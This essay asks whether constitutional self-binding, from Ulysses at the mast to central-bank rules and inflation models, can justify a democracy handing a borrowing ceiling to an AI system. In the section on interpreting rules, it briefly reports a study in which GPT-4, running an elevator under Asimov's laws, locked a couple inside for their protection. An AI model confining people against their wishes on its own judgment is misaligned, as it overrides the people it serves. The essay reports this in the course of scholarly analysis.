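# Constitutional precommitment and democratic self-binding as a model for delegation to AI

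## What it means for a people to bind itself, and to bind itself to an AI

Constitutional precommitment is the idea that a political community can protect itself from its own future mistakes by limiting in advance what it can do. Precommitment, or self-binding, means making a choice now to remove, or make harder, a choice one expects to be tempted by later. A drinker who hands his car keys to a friend at the start of the evening precommits. A country does something similar when it writes a right into a constitution that a simple majority in parliament cannot amend, or when it gives control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers cannot instruct. The social theorist Jon Elster observes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many writers have understood constitutions as devices a people makes to guard itself against mistakes it can foresee.

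Recent work on AI in government touches on the newer question of whether the same justification would cover a democracy that bound itself to the decisions of an AI system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that citizens could hand AI some of the work of taking part in local government, but does not endorse fully replacing human participation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers replacing voting with a sophisticated AI process and rejects the idea, partly because citizens could not share control of the process equally or hold it to account. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) devotes one of its five parts to AI in self-governing communities.

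### The order, the rope, the crew and the wax

The standard picture of self-binding comes from the twelfth book of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has told him how to hear the song and survive. Following her advice, he tells his crew to tie him upright to the mast and to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. He stops their ears with softened wax, and they tie him up and start rowing. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and frowns at the men to release him, but two of them get up and tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, the men take out the wax and untie him.

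Ulysses's plan works for four reasons. He gives the order beforehand, while his head is clear and he knows fairly precisely what is coming. The rope holds him no matter what he later wants. The crew could untie him at any moment but don't, because he told them not to. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song, which would make them want what he wants. But the wax also makes them nearly deaf to their captain, which matters a good deal for politics. If Ulysses had spotted a reef from the mast, he could have warned them only by facial expression.

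In LibreTexts' *Book XII*, Samuel Butler's translation, Circe tells Ulysses he may listen to the Sirens if he likes, but he tells his crew that she ordered it. Most retellings leave out this discrepancy. Ulysses could have put wax in his own ears and needed no rope. He has himself tied up because he wants to hear the song without being shipwrecked, and states that bind themselves usually want something similar. A government that gave up borrowing altogether would be like Ulysses plugging his own ears. Most governments want to keep borrowing in a war or a slump and to be held back the rest of the time, which is harder to arrange.

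The crew has two conflicting orders from the same captain. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound* that grew out of an Oxford lecture of November 2025, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Spinoza had offered an answer in the seventeenth century, in a passage that Elster quotes. He argued that the fundamental laws of a state are the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse a command that breaks those laws are obeying the king, just as the sailors obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his later order. He added that kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to show no favour even to the king. But a judge has to work out whether the king's command breaks the law, whereas a sailor with wax in his ears already knows what to do.

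### Delegating, entrenching, overriding

Delegation means giving another agent authority to decide, with some room for its own judgment. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, by requiring a supermajority or a delay, or by banning amendment. An override is a procedure that lets the people or their parliament set aside a delegate's decision.

Delegation and entrenchment often occur together, but either can exist alone. A parliament that lets an agency set a tariff, but can take the power back next week by simple majority, has delegated without entrenching anything. A constitution that sets a numerical cap on the tax rate has entrenched a rule and delegated very little. Only entrenchment is self-binding. According to the philosopher Bruno Verbeek, Elster defines committing oneself as leaving oneself fewer options later than one would otherwise have had, and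 a delegation that parliament can cancel at will hardly does that.

### A rule that runs by itself and an agent that has to judge

Ulysses' order was unusually easy to carry out. The crew had to notice when they had passed the island, and until then they gave every request the same response. Some laws are nearly as easy to apply. If a statute caps each year's deficit at 3 per cent of national income, a statistician can tell whether the government has kept to it. Other numerical rules require judgement. Costain and de Blas (2012), in *The role of fiscal delegation in a monetary union*, describe a Chilean law that required the government to run a surplus of 1 per cent on average over the economic cycle, with two independent councils to assess whether it did. Applying that rule means deciding where the country is in the cycle, and economists can disagree about that for years.

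An agent further along still is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. For example, an elected government sets an independent central bank's objective, usually stable prices, and the bank adjusts interest rates as it thinks best. Such a delegate has independent judgment, meaning it is free to decide what its instructions require in cases they do not settle.

Developers now steer AI models partly with written principles in ordinary language, and somebody or something has to interpret a principle before it can guide a decision. This makes an AI system unlike the rope, although it is a machine and people talk of programming it as if the instructions fixed the result. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's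 Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. A couple who seemed not to know about a lockdown against a deadly virus wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 responded by shutting the doors and keeping the couple inside. The three laws neither mention locking people in elevators nor clearly rule it out.

The same researchers then tested the problem on a larger scale, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. They asked five openly available models whether responses in real user conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent. Instructions on how to read the rules, modelled on the canons that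 judges use, reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though different instructions helped with different rules.

This is decent evidence that written rules leave AI models room for judgment, but weaker evidence about a borrowing mandate. The five models are modest by the standards of 2026, and a finance ministry would draft something tighter than "humanity's benefit". Disagreement between models also doesn't show that any one model contradicts itself, though it means that whoever picks the model also picks a reading of the rule. Better models would still disagree to some extent, because part of the disagreement comes from the rules. A borrowing mandate exact enough to leave nothing to interpret or estimate would not need an AI, because a spreadsheet could apply it.

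Costain and de Blas would probably reply that the remaining judgment is mostly technical. On their view, deciding whether a budget balances over the long run takes forecasting and accounting skill and is no more political than a central bank's choice of interest rate. That seems right for part of the job, but less so for deciding how much risk of a debt crisis to accept to soften a recession, where two competent forecasters with the same numbers could still disagree. So an AI delegate is closer to Spinoza's judge than to the sailors, even if, like the sailors, it is hard to plead with.

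### The borrowing ceiling

In a hypothetical country, a majority votes in a referendum to give an AI system the power to set a binding yearly ceiling on public borrowing for twelve years. Parliament still chooses taxes and spending within that ceiling, and can override the system only by two-thirds votes in two successive sessions.

Economists have seriously proposed something close to this, without the AI. Costain and de Blas describe a plan that von Hagen and Harden published in 1994 for a "National Debt Board", which would choose the permitted deficit at the start of each year's budget and leave parliament to decide how to meet it. Eichengreen, Hausmann and von Hagen (1999), in *Reforming Budgetary Institutions in Latin America*, argued for a National Fiscal Council. According to Costain and de Blas, this council would limit the yearly change in debt and could raise sales taxes or freeze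 spending if the budget broke the limit. Those extra powers matter because an authority that only announces a limit leaves the job of meeting it to the politicians whose habits caused the trouble. When Costain and de Blas surveyed the field in 2012, many countries had fiscal councils that gave advice, but almost none had one that could make decisions.

In the invented case, the majority at the referendum binds parliament and the ministers most directly, since they lose the power to settle the year's borrowing by ordinary vote. Unlike Ulysses, who bound only himself, the majority also binds the rest of the electorate, including the people who voted no and those who were too young to vote. A child who is seven on referendum day will be a voter before the twelve years are up.

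The AI system cannot carry out the decision alone. It produces a borrowing ceiling, which works only as long as treasury officials, auditors and perhaps courts refuse any borrowing above it.

The arrangement can end when the grant of power lapses after twelve years, or earlier if parliament uses its override. In a chamber of 300 members, an override must win 200 votes twice, so 101 members can keep a ceiling in place. The delay between the two votes may matter more than the threshold. Where a session lasts about a year, the budget that provoked the first vote is nearly spent by the second. An override could therefore change the course of borrowing over several years, but it would be of little use to a government that needed money within months.

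### Whether it is self-binding, and whether it is self-government

This arrangement raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is self-binding, which depends on whether the people who adopt the constraint are the people it binds, and whether the AI carries out their decision or makes decisions of its own. The second is whether a people living under it still governs itself, in the sense that its laws and policies are its own. A vote for the arrangement is at best part of an answer to the first question, and it does not answer the second.

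Self-binding is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-government. Suppose every adult in a country votes to obey a certain general, and his heirs after him, forever. For those who voted, this is almost as pure a case of self-binding as possible, but it ends their self-government. By contrast, a people that inherited its constitution, can amend it fairly easily, and mostly leaves it alone has never bound itself to anything, yet it may govern itself perfectly well.

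*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, by the philosopher János Kis (2009), shows that even Ulysses' case raises both questions. The rope increases Ulysses' capacity for autonomy because it lets him keep to his considered plan while he is enchanted. He also continues to exercise his autonomy at the mast, because he gave the crew precise instructions instead of letting them decide whether and when to untie him. For a political community, Kis sets two conditions of self-government. The citizens as a body must, in a phrase he borrows from Ronald Dworkin, "rule their officials, in the final analysis, rather than vice versa", and the laws must treat each citizen with equal concern and respect. Other theorists use different standards of self-government, and some of the disagreement about precommitment is really disagreement about which standard to use.

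The main positions were developed for constitutions and central banks, so their implications for an AI have to be worked out. Elster at first took Ulysses as the model for a people that foresees its own weakness and rationally guards against it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that even a benevolent and clear-headed government may find that today's best plan is no longer its best choice when the time comes to carry it out, so the problem does not depend on weakness. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asked how a people can consent to rules that pre-empt its later consent, and answered that a people needs some settled rules before it can decide anything together. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster came to doubt the analogy because those who write constitutions mostly bind other people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answers no to both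 questions where citizens disagree in good faith and judges must interpret what the constitution requires. Kis thinks a people can precommit itself to a delegate that uses its own judgment, provided the delegate's procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions than the alternatives and the people keeps the delegate under control. For the borrowing ceiling, that would depend on how well the AI sets it and on whether two-thirds votes in two successive sessions count as control.

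## Elster's first view: self-binding as a rational cure for weakness

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster was mainly interested in individuals, who often know in advance that they will fail to do what they think best. Ulysses was rational enough to plan ahead, but not so rational that he could enjoy the song and sail on without being tied to the mast. Elster described this predicament as "being weak and knowing it". He called the remedy imperfect rationality, which means indirectly reaching the result that a fully rational person would reach directly. He considered self-binding the main way to do this.

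This idea gives the political analogy most of its appeal. A drinker who hands over his car keys has noticed something true about himself and acted on it, which takes better judgment than trusting to luck. If a people can do the same, then it exercises its judgment when it adopts a constitutional limit. That would answer the common complaint that such limits treat citizens like children.

### What counts as binding oneself

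Elster offered no formal definition of self-binding, but he set five criteria that any definition must meet. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation on constitutional precommitment, quotes all five and illustrates most of them with examples about smokers.

1. The agent makes one decision now in order to make it more likely that he will carry out another decision later. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes, so as to have none when the craving comes, has bound himself. A smoker who forgets her packet at home has not, even if she also gets through the day without smoking.
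2. If the act changes the options open to the agent later, the new set must not contain everything in the old one. This excludes giving something up today merely to have more of it tomorrow. Rothwell's own example of real binding is a patient prone to misusing a prescribed drug, who asks the pharmacist to hand it over in small amounts.
3. The decision must set up some causal process in the outside world. Firmly resolving to quit is not enough. Elster called such resolutions "decisions to decide" and expected little from them, since someone who has failed repeatedly has good reason to expect to fail again.
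4. Binding oneself must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it. A smoker who plans to build up willpower at the gym has chosen badly if getting to the gym takes as much willpower as not smoking.
5. The agent must do something, and not merely refrain from undoing something. Elster's example is moral education. An adult who still lives by his parents' teaching has not bound himself to it just by never rebelling, because preferring to stay somewhere doesn't show that one would have chosen to go there.

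The criterion about options is the hardest to interpret. Rothwell reads it strictly, so that an agent who could still do the tempting thing has not bound himself. Elster's wording and examples support a weaker reading. One of his techniques is to tell your friends that you are giving up smoking. You can still smoke afterwards, but not without sarcastic comments, and Elster counts smoking without them as a lost option. Rothwell herself emphasizes this passage when she argues that people take the idea of constraint too literally. Elster even thought that making an act more burdensome, combined with changing one's desires, usually works better than making it physically impossible, which often involves too great a sacrifice. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, he again lists making options more burdensome or delaying them alongside removing them. The weaker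 reading seems right, and political precommitment depends on it, because people who are determined enough can almost always change a constitution.

### From the smoker to the electorate

Elster's claim about elections takes up no more than a paragraph of the 1979 book. He thought that a direct democracy, in which citizens vote on every issue or can recall their representatives at any moment, would keep reversing its plans and be "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient". Periodic elections could then count as the electorate's way of protecting itself from its own impulsiveness. Voters who can dismiss a government only every four or five years have to let it get through the painful months of a policy before they judge it.

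He also took up a suggestion by the economist Assar Lindbeck that elections should come at random intervals. Politicians who know the date of the next election can get unpopular measures over with early and save the popular ones for the end of the term. They can't do this if an election might come at any time. Random timing would also restrain voters, who could not call an election whenever they liked.

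Elster made these claims tentatively and later withdrew the one about elections. Even in 1979 he concluded that later generations need not feel bound by their predecessors and have no legitimate right to bind their successors. This conclusion limits how much of a constitution could count as self-binding.

Other writers made the comparison with fewer reservations. Spinoza's kings bind themselves for a whole reign, against temptations they cannot describe beforehand, by telling their judges to ignore unlawful royal commands. Spinoza thought this necessary because kings are men, not gods, and the Sirens often enchant them. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Rothwell sums up the economist Friedrich Hayek's view as Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to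 it*, Elster (2003) discusses the traditional claim behind such images, that people make a cold decision now to prevent hot decisions later.

Hayek's argument doesn't depend on the comparison with drunkenness, because a majority can be clear-headed and still act in haste. He wrote that a constitution puts the people's long-term objectives ahead of their immediate ones, without limiting their will absolutely. In a passage that FEE, a free-market foundation, reprints, he compares a legislature with a judge. We want a judge to apply the general law even when a particular reason tempts him to bend it, and a legislature to keep to general principles even when a temporary aim tempts it to break them.

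The political philosopher Samuel Freeman moved further from the comparison with a drunkard. In a 1990 article on judicial review, the power of courts to set aside statutes, he described a constitution as a "rational and shared precommitment among free and equal sovereign citizens". This precommitment keeps citizens from later changing their minds and departing from a just constitution they have agreed on. Unlike Ulysses' private arrangement with his crew, it is shared. Each citizen gives up the chance to exploit the others when in the majority, and in return is protected from exploitation when in the minority.

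*A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) explains the role of courts in the argument and lists Elster, Hayek and Freeman among its defenders. A people first entrenches certain rights, then lets courts strike down statutes that conflict with them, which makes the rights hard to ignore. González-Ricoy compares this to a smoker who commits herself to paying her partner a small fee for every cigarette. He also draws a parallel with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that free will is having desires about our desires and being able to restrain the lower ones with the higher. If that is right, a people that restrains its parliament in the name of rights it has chosen might be more democratic than one that lets every temporary majority do as it likes.

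This still leaves open why the earlier decision should win. Peter was sober when he made his, but there is no similar test for a whole people. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, as González-Ricoy presents him, looks at how people decide. On rare occasions citizens take a close interest in a fundamental question, argue about it at length and reach wide agreement. The rest of the time most of them take little interest, and their representatives trade votes. Citizens have reason to protect what they settled on those rare occasions from what politicians do the rest of the time. By this reasoning, a borrowing ceiling approved by referendum after a year of public argument would have a better claim to prevail than a budget that coalition partners put together overnight. A ceiling approved in a referendum that few people followed would have no such claim.

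### Evidence that people want to bind themselves

Some people will accept a restriction on themselves even when they get nothing else for it. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered 710 of its clients an account that they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28 per cent) opened it. Most of them also paid a small fee for a savings box that only the bank could unlock, although anyone could have broken it open. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

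After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. That was only about 8 US dollars, but roughly four-fifths of what they had held before. The estimate is shaky because it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The average gain was also not significantly larger than in a group whom marketers had only visited and encouraged to save, and half the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people want to bind themselves than that binding makes them save.

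It is less clear what they wanted to be protected from. Women whose survey answers showed preference reversal (impatience about money now but patience about money in six months) were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, as Elster's theory would predict. The effect for men was small and could have been due to chance. But a locked account also keeps money from relatives. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power to spend more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who locks up her savings so that her husband can't spend them is binding him at least as much as herself.

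People can also misjudge how weak they are. In *When Commitment Fails*, a later study of savers in the Philippines, John argues that commitment helps people who fully foresee their own weakness but can harm those who foresee only part of it. The second group underestimate how strong a penalty they need, sign up for one too weak to hold them, and end up paying it. A country that made its override too easy could make the same mistake, paying for a new institution while still borrowing as it did before.

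Psychiatry offers a case closer to Ulysses, because the person asks others to use force. Seneca already mentions people who, having lost control of themselves in illness, order that nobody obey them when they are ill again. In a modern self-binding directive, someone with a recurring mental illness consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a member of the treatment team also signs it, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). A patient might want one because doctors can usually compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and by then the patient may already have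 done social and financial damage that they will regret (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought it a good idea for a person's advance plan to hold even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, while 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against. The researchers also studied the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking, while 40 per cent of the 65 opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been compulsorily detained.

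The 77 per cent is probably too high for patients in general. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But other research also suggests that patients favour self-binding. *Mental Health Service Users’ Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a systematic review, reports that patients preferred binding directives in eight of the nine studies that looked at legal force. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared research in three European countries. According to *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, the comparison found that patients and others with a direct stake had few or no worries that the person who signs and the person treated later might be different selves.

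These directives resemble delegation to an AI more than tying Ulysses to the mast does, because somebody has to judge whether the crisis has begun, whereas Ulysses' sailors only had to watch the island go by. Gergel and colleagues say the main worry about the directives is how to be sure, when doctors step in early, that a patient has really lost the capacity to decide.

None of this is evidence about electorates. The closest evidence in this literature is a 1986 poll, which González-Ricoy cites from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. It found that 71 per cent of British people believed a bill of rights would improve their democracy. Dworkin took this as a sign of a preference that would still have to be tested in a long public debate. He was right to be cautious, because a poll measures majority opinion only at the time it is taken.

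### The borrowing ceiling against Elster's criteria

Whether the referendum on the borrowing ceiling meets the criterion of intention depends on why people voted yes. Voters are binding themselves if they expect to demand too much borrowing and want to prevent it, but not if they expect the other party to win the next election and want to limit its borrowing. A real majority would include both kinds of voter, and their ballots would be identical.

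The arrangement meets the criterion about options as Elster words it, but not on Rothwell's stricter reading. Parliament can still exceed the ceiling with enough votes and time, but no longer by a simple majority in a single session, just as Elster's smoker can no longer smoke without facing sarcasm.

Officials refuse to borrow above the AI system's number, so there is a process in the outside world. But that process depends on the judgment of both the system and the officials, so it is not causal in the way a rope is. Jeremy Waldron later pressed this point with the example of a friend who holds a drinker's car keys. Relying on judgment does not seem to disqualify the arrangement, though, because Ulysses, Elster's own example, relied on his crew.

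The referendum is likely to meet less resistance than a vote against a particular hospital or tax cut, because people usually find it easier to support restraint in general. But a country that adopts a borrowing ceiling without a fight may be one that would have borrowed sensibly anyway. Tocqueville joked that Americans took most care against a taste they did not have, since they let their towns censor plays although hardly anyone went to the theatre, while allowing great freedom of language elsewhere.

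Voting in a referendum is an act, so the people who voted yes meet the last criterion. A child who was seven on referendum day does not, because the ceiling is already in place when she reaches voting age, and if she never campaigns against it, she has only left it alone. The twelve-year limit helps if renewal requires a new vote. If the ceiling renewed automatically whenever nobody objected, after a generation hardly anyone living under it would have acted to adopt it.

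### The argument for binding to an AI, step by step

Put as strongly as Elster's first view allows, the argument for the borrowing ceiling runs as follows.

1. If the people and its parliament decide each year's borrowing afresh, they will often borrow more than the same people thinks wise on reflection.
2. The people foresees this at a time when its judgment is good.
3. An agent who foresees such weakness acts rationally in removing the tempting choice or making it costlier, and the restraint is then the agent's own doing even while it chafes.
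4. A people can be an agent of this kind, so that those who vote for the ceiling and those who live under it for twelve years count as one self.
5. In setting the ceiling each year, the AI system carries out what the people decided at the referendum and does not put a decision of its own in its place.
6. Therefore the referendum is an act of rational self-binding.
7. The AI system sets the ceiling more reliably than a fixed rule, a council of experts or parliament would.
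8. The override and the twelve-year limit leave the people with the final say.
9. A people that has rationally bound itself to a reliable delegate, and keeps the final say, still governs itself.
10. Therefore the people living under the ceiling still governs itself.

Steps 1 to 6 concern whether the arrangement is self-binding, and the rest concern self-government. Someone could accept step 6 but reject step 10, for instance because they think the override is too slow to count as a final say.

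The savers in Mindanao and the patients in Britain support premise 3, and they show that individuals can have the self-knowledge that premise 2 attributes to a people. They don't support premise 4, because it was clear in each case whose money or illness was involved. Elster's first account also gives premise 4 little support. He offered the account as a possible interpretation of elections, and his conclusion that no generation has the right to bind the next would rule out applying it to any ceiling that lasted long enough to do so.

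## Time inconsistency: why citizens with no weakness of will may want to bind their government

The argument for the borrowing ceiling assumed a people that borrows more than it thinks wise. On Elster's first view this is weakness of will, so anyone who doubts that electorates are weak-willed could reject the premise. Economists have another reason for a government to bind itself, which they call time inconsistency. A plan can stop being the best choice by the time it is due to be carried out, even though nobody has learnt anything new or changed what they want.

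### Plans that change as the date gets closer

The idea began with a single consumer whose tastes do shift. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which opens with Ulysses' order to his crew to tie him tighter, Strotz (1955) asked whether a man who plans the best way to spread his spending over the coming years will keep to his plan if he is free to reconsider it and everything turns out as he expected. Strotz concluded that he generally won't.

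People discount the future, giving less weight to a pleasure the longer they have to wait for it. Take someone who values anything in the future at 60 per cent of what it would be worth to him today, whether it is one year away or six. If he can have 10 now or 14 next year, he takes the 10, because the 14 is worth only 8.4 to him. If he can have 10 in five years or 14 in six, he prefers the 14, because he values them at 6 and 8.4. But when the five years are up, he can have the 10 immediately, so he takes it instead. Strotz proved that a person is sure to avoid such reversals only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that every extra year of waiting takes off the same percentage.

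A man who knows this about himself can precommit, as members of Christmas savings clubs do, and as Strotz did by having his university spread nine months' salary over twelve. Or he can give up on the best plan and choose the best of those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Precommitment is the better strategy when the future is certain. It is less common than one might expect because the future is usually uncertain and people also value keeping their options open.

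Strotz was much less sure than Elster that the earlier plan should prevail. He thought that the man who drops yesterday's plan is "a different person with a new discount function", and that a person over time is an infinity of individuals, whose interests are as hard to weigh against each other as those of different people. He suggested trusting people's decisions about the future as long as none of it is close. On this view, a person can judge fairly between himself in five years and himself in fifteen, so he should be free to make a commitment that starts a couple of years from now. By this test, a borrowing ceiling should take effect some time after it is adopted. But people who want to put off austerity also prefer a late start, as in Strotz's own political example of a decision to balance the budget "not this year, but next".

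### Houses on the flood plain

Strotz's consumer expects to give in to temptation, but Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the same problem can arise without such temptation. They assumed a government that wants exactly what its citizens want, never changes its goal, and knows the effects its policies will have. They compared binding this government to a rule with giving it discretion, which means letting it choose afresh in each period.

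Suppose it is best for everyone if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. The government announces that it will never build levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that a sensible government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build on the plain, and the army engineers then build the levees.

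Nobody in this example is weak-willed or foolish. Once the houses are there, building the levees is the right decision, and the government would be wrong to let the residents drown to honor an earlier announcement. The rope kept Ulysses from acting on a mistaken view of what was good for him, whereas a law against building on the flood plain prevents a situation in which the right decision is expensive.

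The problem arises because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. The best plan therefore takes account of how next year's policy affects what people do this year. By next year, this year's decisions are in the past, and a government choosing again has no reason to count that effect. Kydland and Prescott argued that a government with discretion can weigh every future consequence of its decision and still get a worse result than the best plan would have produced, so the problem is not short-sightedness.

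Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but a country that always did this would have fewer new drugs. Kydland and Prescott also applied the point to constitutions. Workers who control the government might rationally adopt a constitution that forbids them to seize capitalists' wealth. People save more when they know their wealth is safe, and the extra capital makes labour more productive and raises wages.

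This changed the long-running debate over rules and discretion. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government that liked what a rule prescribed could always choose to do it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising the result was. People have obvious reasons to complain about a greedy despot, or in a society whose members want different things, but Kydland and Prescott found grounds for complaint even in a society of identical households.

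### The inflation example in numbers

The best-known case is inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, built on an example of Kydland and Prescott's, and a simplified version needs only two equations:

output gap = inflation − expected inflation

cost = inflation² + (output gap − 2)²

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it normally produces. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output goes up. If inflation is as expected, output stays at its normal level.

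In the cost equation, everyone, including the government, dislikes inflation and output that differs from 2 above normal. They want output above normal because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work somewhat less than would be best for the country as a whole. Barro and Gordon wrote their version in terms of unemployment, but the reasoning is the same.

Suppose first that the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its promise. Inflation is zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. The output gap is also zero, which is 2 below what everyone would like, so the total loss is 2², or 4.

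If people believe the promise and the government breaks it, expected inflation is zero and each point of actual inflation adds a point to output. The government's best choice is then inflation of 1, which gives a loss of 1 from inflation and 1 from the remaining shortfall in output, for a total of 2. Everyone is better off than if the government had kept its promise, including the people it deceived.

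But people can work this out, so they won't expect zero. If they expect 1, the government's best choice is 1.5. If they expect 1.5, its best choice is 1.75. In general, its best choice is half of expected inflation plus 1, which equals expected inflation only at 2. At that point the government has no reason to surprise anyone. Output is back at its normal level, so the cost is 4 for inflation and 4 for the shortfall in output, for a total of 8.

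The loss under discretion is therefore twice the loss under a kept promise, and the extra inflation does not raise output. The government cannot fix this just by choosing zero inflation. If people expect inflation of 2 and it delivers zero, output falls to 2 below normal, 4 short of what everyone wants, and the loss rises to 16. Barro and Gordon compared telling a government in this position to keep prices stable with telling firms to produce more from the same inputs. The advice is useless unless something changes what people expect, as a binding rule would.

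A government that cared about its reputation might manage without a rule. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon 1983) assumes that after a broken promise people expect the discretionary rate of inflation for one period and then trust the government again. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the government's loss by 2 this year and increases it by 4 next year, so the government keeps its word if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's. In the paper's own model, which has a slightly different loss equation, the threat of losing trust is never quite strong enough to sustain zero inflation, but it does sustain a better outcome than discretion.

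Reputation also fails when everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the government has no future trust to lose, so it will inflate. People expect that, so good behaviour the year before would not win it any trust, and Barro and Gordon note that the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Governments with fixed terms are in a similar position, which is one reason to want a restraint that outlasts them.

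### A banker with different priorities, and a price for overruling him

Banning inflation outright would solve the problem in the example if nothing unexpected ever happened. But suppose a slump knocks 3 off output after people have agreed their wages, and slumps are too rare for anyone to allow for them. With inflation fixed at zero, output is 5 short of what everyone wants, and the loss is 25. Some inflation would reduce that loss, but the ban forbids it.

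In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, who puts more weight on keeping inflation down than society does. A banker who minds inflation twice as much as everyone else is less tempted to surprise people with inflation. People know this, so inflation settles at 1 instead of 2. In a slump the banker still allows some inflation, but less than society would want at that point.

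The banker's aversion to inflation should therefore have a limit. A banker who puts four times society's weight on inflation reduces the loss in an ordinary year to 4.25. One who cared only about inflation would reduce it by just another 0.25, but would increase the loss in each slump by about 4.4. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed adding an override, which lets the government set aside the banker's decision if it accepts a penalty that it fixed when it set up the arrangement. The penalty is large enough to deter the government in ordinary years, but not in an extreme slump. The banker knows this, so in such a slump he raises inflation just enough that overruling him is no longer worth the penalty, and the government never uses the override.

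The table applies both ideas to the example. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the banker in the last three rows cares only about inflation and gives way only to avoid an override.

| Arrangement | Inflation, ordinary year | Cost, ordinary year | Inflation, slump | Cost, slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| Banker with twice society's weight on inflation | 1 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
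| Banker with four times society's weight | 0.5 | 4.25 | 1.1 | 20.6 |
| Override at a price of 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| Override at a price of 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| Override at a price of 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 |

The last three arrangements all let the government override the banker, and a constitutional lawyer might describe them in the same words, but their effects depend on the penalty the government incurs for overriding. When the penalty is 0.5, the government can credibly threaten an override every year, and the banker has to let inflation rise to 1 to prevent it. When the penalty is 20, the government would never override, because doing so in the slump would save only 12.5, and the country might as well have banned inflation outright. A penalty of 2 exactly cancels what the government could gain from surprise inflation in an ordinary year, but it is small compared with the gain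 from overriding in the slump, so the banker gives way then. An override works well here if the penalty is larger than the government's gain from using it in an ordinary year and much smaller than its gain in an emergency.

In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) treat commitment the same way for governments that fix their exchange rate: the stronger the commitment, the more a government loses by breaking it. They see that potential loss as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments.

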